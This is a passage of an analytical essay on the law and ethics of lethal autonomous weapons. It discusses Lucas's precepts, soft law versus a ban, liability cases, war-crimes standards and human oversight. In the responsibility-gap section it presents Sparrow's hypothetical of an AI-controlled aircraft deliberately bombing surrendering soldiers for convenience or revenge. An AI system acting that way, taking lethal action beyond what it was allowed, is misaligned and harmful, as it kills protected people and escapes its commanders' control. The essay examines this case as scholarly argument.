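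On September 25 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the exclusion, as reported in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a company which openly enforces limits on its product does not pose the kind of risk the law covers. Hegseth responded that the department "does what is right for the Country and our Warriors". Anthropic disagreed and pointed out that another federal court had found a parallel designation unlawful. It then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that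 it would probably agree to rehear it.

Lucas's principles partly support both sides. A supplier that doubts whether its product can meet the standard ought to hold it back. But Lucas also makes the law the limit on what a weapon may do, and "all lawful uses" stays within that limit. He assumes that the buyer sets the restrictions and the company complies, so his precepts offer no guidance for a company that wants stricter ones. The D.C. Circuit's Anthropic ruling makes holding a product back more expensive. The technology industry association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

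### Soft law or a ban

Governments could prohibit the weapons if companies and buyers can't be relied on to stop themselves, but Lucas preferred soft law. He credits the approach to Marchant and colleagues, who included a retired brigadier general and a Navy lawyer as well as academics. Their 2011 paper is more neutral about soft law than he is. It describes soft law as one option alongside treaties and changes to national policy or the law of war, and calls for a national and international discussion before anyone deploys lethal robots. Two years later, Lucas wrote that soft law was "required" instead of a rush toward "unenforceable treaties".

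Lucas wrote down what the people in the debate already seemed to agree on, then invited them to correct it. He had already tried this for cyber conflict. He thought many governments would reject a ban on autonomous weapons and nobody could enforce it against them, so it would weaken respect for international law in general. He also argued that existing law already applies to people who design or use such weapons recklessly. The treaty against antipersonnel mines gives him some support, since the United States, China, Russia and 34 other countries were still outside it in 2011. It also supports his opponents, because most countries had joined.

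Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty prohibiting the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, mainly on the grounds that such weapons could not comply with the law. A ban would also avoid some of the trouble with testing, because nobody would have to trust a manufacturer's trials, and it would let governments act before armies had spent too much to turn back. Inspecting for compliance would be difficult, though, because a drone that waits for an officer's approval may differ only in its software from one that doesn't. The organization also urged roboticists to adopt a professional code of conduct, so it evidently saw no conflict between a ban and soft law.

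Much of Lucas's proposal isn't really soft law, since a government would have to enforce the compulsory seminar and the signed form that people must file before they can continue working. Lucas doubts that a treaty would work because some governments have little regard for international law, but those governments are also unlikely to send their engineers to an eight-hour class on it. The precepts would be most useful in countries whose procurement agencies took them seriously, and those countries would probably also keep a treaty if they signed one.

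Diplomats have since had much of the difficulty that Lucas predicted. They have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. By September 2026, more than 70 countries supported using an existing draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But on November 21, a conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published in the newsletter of a group that campaigns for a treaty.

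The outcome supports Lucas's doubts about the willingness of major powers, but it doesn't show that a ban would be worthless. Countries that want one could still negotiate it elsewhere without Russia and the United States. A code of practice could also go ahead without their consent but, like a treaty they hadn't joined, it wouldn't restrain the countries most determined to build the weapons.

Lucas thought that refining his precepts would achieve more than further "moral hand-wringing" about the risks of the technology. The political scientist Benjamin Banta criticized this impatience with moral debate in 2018, and the precepts give some grounds for his complaint. Lucas offers them as an emerging consensus, but Sparrow, Sharkey and Asaro wanted to outlaw the weapons and would hardly have agreed that a robot satisfies morality by passing the Arkin test. They could more easily have accepted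 precept 6, which requires human oversight of the decision to attack. Lucas credits Asaro's philosophical work for that precept, so at least one of his rules came out of the moral debate he wanted to cut short.

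## Who answers when a military robot does wrong

### The responsibility gap

Robots that pass Lucas's tests will still sometimes kill people they should not, and critics doubt that anyone could fairly be blamed for those deaths. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004, and in 2007 Sparrow based his case against lethal autonomy on a version of it.

In his example, an aircraft controlled by advanced artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has broken. The aircraft knows that they are surrendering and has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that it wants revenge for other robots. Sparrow argues roughly as follows:

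1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes. Otherwise the army treats its enemies like vermin, and the relatives of the dead never learn who killed them and why.
2. The candidates are the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine.
3. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control.
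4. The officer is not responsible once the machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer does not control the choice.
5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
6. So it is wrong to send such machines to war.

Sparrow accepts that some accidents in any war are nobody's fault. His first premise rules out only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to be held responsible for what they do.

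The second premise can be challenged because it leaves out companies and governments. Sparrow's wording of the first premise also allows someone simply to "accept responsibility" for a death, which a defense ministry could do before it deploys the weapon. Sparrow objects that it is unfair to punish an officer for something the officer could not control. Although a ministry cannot be imprisoned, this objection is much weaker when applied to a ministry that apologizes and pays compensation.

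### Malfunctions and war crimes

Lucas agrees with Sparrow that the machine cannot be held responsible, and goes further. In his 2013 essay, Lucas writes that machines lack beliefs, intentions and desires, and so "by definition cannot themselves commit war crimes". They can only malfunction, or do what people have set them up to do. On this view, Sparrow's vengeful aircraft is impossible, since a machine without desires cannot seek revenge. Investigators would look to the people who designed, built and launched the aircraft, and Lucas maintains that courts can already punish those people for recklessness or criminal negligence.

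This argument works better against a vengeful machine than against an unpredictable one, because software can surprise its makers without having desires. If the checkpoint gun keeps adjusting its target recognition after delivery and starts to treat wedding convoys as attacks, the programmers may not have foreseen it, which is all that Sparrow's third premise requires. Lucas's rules on testing provide a better answer. Whoever fields a gun that can change in untested ways has done something wrong before it shoots anyone, and is responsible for taking that risk even though nobody decided to kill the people in the convoy.

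To support his claim that the law already covers such people, Lucas cites a 2011 paper he wrote with Marchant and others. He and his coauthors took no position there on whether Sparrow was right, and they called for further investigation of who is responsible. When ASU News announced the paper in *Article by law professor looks at implications of lethal autonomous military robots*, Lucas said that what the law permits "remains to be clarified". The two positions are compatible, because courts can punish recklessness without a settled list of permitted weapons, but he sounded much surer in 2013.

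Peter Asaro has warned that states could blame a malfunction instead of taking responsibility for their own decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. Lucas's vocabulary makes that excuse easier, so what his rules require after a malfunction matters a great deal.

### One shooting, four histories

The 2011 article asked manufacturers to take due care, and the 2013 precepts set out what follows when they do and when they don't.

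Precept 8 covers errors that "might reasonably and randomly be expected to occur" even when everyone takes due care. Product liability law then applies, and the victims or their families must receive full and fair compensation. Precept 9 covers people who design or build a system in "culpable ignorance" or willful disregard of the precepts, including those who fail to perform tests or try to falsify them. They face prosecution for criminal negligence, reckless endangerment or even war crimes. Although the precepts are voluntary guidelines, Lucas would accept the death penalty in countries that have it.

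Suppose that the checkpoint gun mistakes a minibus for a car bomb and kills the family inside. The contract allows wrongful fire in 1% of encounters and limits the gun to paved roads in daylight. Who answers depends on what happened before the shooting:

- The company tested honestly and the gun met the benchmark. This is an accident under precept 8. The family receives compensation, presumably from the manufacturer, and nobody goes to prison.
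- The company skipped the trials with minibuses to meet a deadline. The managers who decided this answer under precept 9. As Lucas words it, the omission is enough, even if the trials would not have revealed the fault. A court hearing an ordinary negligence claim would usually want proof that skipping them made a difference.
- The gun failed the trials and a manager changed the results. Precept 9 applies again, with a much stronger case for severe punishment, because the manager knew that the gun was unfit. The officer who relied on the report has done nothing wrong, and neither have engineers who knew nothing of the change.
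- The tests were sound, but a captain put the gun on a dirt track at night. The captain answers, unless the company buried the restriction in a manual or a superior ordered the move.

The last case shows an omission in precept 9, which mentions research, design and manufacture, but not use. Lucas evidently wants to hold the captain to account, since precept 6 forbids operators to shed accountability for an attack, and elsewhere in the essay he includes reckless "ultimate use" among the things courts can already punish. Sparrow would probably agree, because he thinks responsibility passes to the user when a manufacturer has disclosed a weapon's limits.

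### Who pays for an honest accident

American law may deny the family compensation in the case Lucas wrote precept 8 to address. The leading decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), concerned the death of David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted, he survived a crash off Virginia Beach in 1983 but could not get out of the helicopter and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, complaining among other things that the escape hatch opened outward, as the government's contract required.

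The U.S. Supreme Court held that the makers of military equipment are not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions hold:

1. The government approved "reasonably precise specifications".
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

An honestly tested checkpoint gun might satisfy all three. With the benchmark in its contract, the company could argue that the government approved a gun that wrongly fires in 1% of encounters, and that the gun it delivered met that standard. The government is immune from claims arising from combat in wartime, so the family would get only what the army chose to pay.

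The company's argument is weaker than it looks, however, because a benchmark specifies a result and leaves the design open. The Court in *Boyle* discussed a government contract for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not how to build the unit. State law could still require a safety feature, since the manufacturer could add it and still meet the contract. Likewise, a gun maker can meet a 1% benchmark and still have a duty to the public to make the gun safer.

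The rules of engagement are more likely to protect the manufacturer from liability. If the contract requires engineers to program the gun to fire on any vehicle that passes the second barrier without braking, and the minibus had lost its brakes, the family's complaint is about a design the government ordered. Lucas's proposal includes both kinds of term. The more exactly the government specifies the gun's rules, the more liability it probably takes from the manufacturer, and the government has immunity.

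A company that skipped or falsified the tests is in a worse position. Its gun may not conform to the contract, and if it hid a failed trial, it also broke the duty to warn. The *Boyle* rule is weaker against a company that avoids learning of a danger, since that company has nothing to disclose. Lucas's phrase "culpable ignorance" is useful here because it treats choosing not to find out as a wrong in itself.

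A recent case confirms that contractors who disobey the government's instructions cannot rely on its protection. In 2016 the company Fluor was running services at Bagram Airfield when an Afghan employee of one of its subcontractors carried out a suicide bombing on the base that killed five people. Fluor was supposed to escort him whenever he was away from his work site, but he walked around the base unsupervised for nearly an hour. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the blast, sued Fluor for negligence. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the suit could proceed because the military had neither ordered nor authorized what Fluor did.

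*Hencely* concerned a service contract, not the design of a weapon, but the majority discussed *Boyle* at length and read it narrowly. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that plaintiffs may now advance by showing a gap between what the government wanted and what the company did. Skipping a test that the contract required would be such a gap. The ruling therefore makes Lucas's detailed contracts of some use to victims who can obtain them. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that such trials could expose sensitive documents and put military decisions before a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) pointed out that Congress could still extend contractors' protection by statute.

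Even a successful lawsuit might not satisfy Sparrow. In *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch (2015) accepted that negligence suits can compensate victims and deter some carelessness, but argued that they achieve less than criminal punishment. It also expected most of the people involved to escape liability because of legal obstacles.

### When negligence is not a war crime

Lucas's threat of prosecution for war crimes is harder to reconcile with existing law. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires that the accused acted with intent and knowledge, and negligence involves neither. An engineer who carelessly skips a test does not intend the gun to kill civilians and may believe that it works.

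Other courts sometimes accept less. According to *War torts* (Crootof, 2016), war crimes must be "willful" under international law and most national systems, a term that can mean intent or recklessness depending on the offense. The manager who falsified the results knew that the gun had failed and that soldiers would use it near civilians, and so might qualify as reckless. The managers who skipped the minibus trials would be much harder to convict unless they had strong reason to expect a failure. Ordinary charges such as fraud or manslaughter seem more promising in both cases.

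Lucas conflates negligence with willful wrongdoing. He calls precept 9 the principle of criminal negligence, yet he wants offenders tried at the International Criminal Court for the "willful commission of war crimes". Such a trial would require either proof of something worse than negligence or a change in the law. His claim that a suitable criminal-law regime already exists is therefore more convincing for national courts than for the international one.

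Prosecutors can also pursue commanders who knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to stop them. The "should have known" standard is closer to negligence, but the rule still requires a crime by a subordinate, and Lucas's best reply to Sparrow is that robots cannot commit crimes. If he is right, prosecutors cannot use this rule against an officer who ignores reports that the gun is shooting at minibuses. The officer can be guilty only of the officer's own conduct, such as continuing to use the gun after the reports.

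Crootof accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes cause serious violations without anyone acting willfully, and thinks nobody should face criminal punishment for them. She proposes that states pay for them as "war torts", modeled on the civil wrongs for which people sue each other under domestic law. A war tort suits the honest accident better than product liability does, because the family would have a claim against the state that sent the gun, whatever its contract with the manufacturer said. Her proposal resembles Lucas's original model of a government that pays for its soldiers' mistakes, but payment would be a legal duty rather than depend on the government's good intentions.

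### A permitted rate of failure

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend on philosophical grounds a division like Lucas's between accidents and crimes. They first reject Sparrow's comparison of robots with child soldiers. The Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony abducted children, armed them and led them into massacres, and they have no doubt that he and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings. Adults who give weapons to someone not competent to use them are responsible for the results. The same should hold for officers who deploy robots that are not quite capable of making their own moral decisions.

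Simpson and Müller then turn to ordinary engineering. Suppose a bridge must withstand any flood that occurs more often than once in 300 years. If it collapses in a lesser flood because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it when it was rated for five, the driver is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a sound bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame, because making it stronger would have taken resources from better uses. They call the required reliability the tolerance level. For a weapon, it would include how often the machine may attack noncombatants, for example once for every hundred attacks on combatants.

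Blame depends on this level. Regulators are to blame if they fail to regulate, engineers if they build a weapon that falls short of the level, and commanders if they use the weapon outside its stated conditions. When everyone has met their obligations and the robot still kills a civilian, nobody is to blame, but someone may still owe compensation. Similarly, the maker of a malaria drug known to cause occasional hallucinations can be responsible for harm to a patient without having been wrong to sell the drug. This distinction between blame and responsibility supports precept 8 and gives Sparrow part of what he wants, because someone can answer for the death even if nobody deserves punishment.

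It would also be hard to prove that the checkpoint gun exceeds its 1% limit. The death of one family does not show this, just as one patient's hallucinations do not show that a drug causes them too often. A gun that exactly meets the limit would make an average of two mistakes in 200 encounters, but about one time in twenty it would make five or more by chance. A court would need the army's record of every encounter to tell whether the mistakes came from a defect or from chance.

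Simpson and Müller think the hardest objection to permitting robots that will kill some civilians is that they move danger from one side's soldiers to the other side's civilians, who never agreed to it. They discuss philosopher James Lenman's example, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 will die. One policy would halve everyone's risk, and about 20 people would die. Another would reduce the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Only about 11 people would die under the second policy, but it seems unfair because it makes the minority's risk five times higher than before.

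Simpson and Müller reply that robots need not resemble the second policy. Civilians in a war already face danger from human soldiers. If a force with robots endangers civilians less than an all-human force would, the civilians gain too, even though the soldiers gain more. Simpson and Müller require this reduction and also that the remaining risk be as low as technology allows.

These conditions are stricter than the Arkin test, which a robot can pass by equaling soldiers. If soldiers wrongly fire in 1% of encounters and a gun does so in 0.9%, the gun passes the Arkin test, but it fails Simpson and Müller's second condition if engineers could feasibly reach 0.3%. Their first condition also concerns the total danger to civilians, which can rise even if each gun makes fewer mistakes than the soldiers it replaces. If an army replaces ten checkpoints run by soldiers with forty run by guns that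 wrongly fire half as often, and traffic at each checkpoint stays the same, wrongful shootings double.

Their argument strengthens Lucas's position, but it requires more than he does. It also adds the public regulator that his scheme lacks, with a duty to license robots only after thorough testing. It helps less with a machine that keeps learning after it is licensed, because the tests may no longer describe how it behaves.

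### Replacing soldiers without replacing judgment

Precept 6 forbids delegating a decision to attack "solely to an unmanned system in the absence of human oversight". But if the checkpoint gun is reliable enough to replace a soldier under precept 5, it is not obvious why the gun needs a supervisor or what the supervisor must do.

One reading requires an officer to approve every shot. The gun would then have no lethal autonomy, and precept 5 would let it replace the soldier who aims but not the one who decides. On a looser reading, the officer sets the rules, switches the gun on and can switch it off. This permits lethal autonomy but makes the prohibition weak, since someone switches on almost every weapon. On a middle reading, the gun acts alone in clear cases and refers doubtful ones to an officer. According to the Markkula Center's summary of his Santa Clara talk, Lucas expected robots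 to seek authorization as human commanders do, which fits the middle reading best. On this view the two precepts are consistent, because soldiers also act without asking in some situations and need permission in others.

Sparrow doubted that oversight would last. When he contacted the manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems project, the manager quickly insisted that a person would approve each use of lethal force. But Sparrow expected battles to become too fast for human decisions and enemies to attack the communication links on which supervisors depend. Once one country could fight without supervisors, others would have a strong incentive to copy it. Obeying Precept 6 would then put armies at the greatest disadvantage in the battles where they most wanted robots.

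A person who approves each shot may also depend on the machine. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marking aircraft as friendly or hostile. If the computer marks an airliner as hostile, the pilot makes the final decision but has little chance of getting it right. An officer at the checkpoint who sees a red box around a minibus and has three seconds to cancel the shot is in much the same position. Under Precept 6, this officer remains accountable, which risks the same unfairness Sparrow identified in blaming commanders. To avoid that unfairness, the rule would have to include how much time and independent information a supervisor needs, and Lucas specifies neither.
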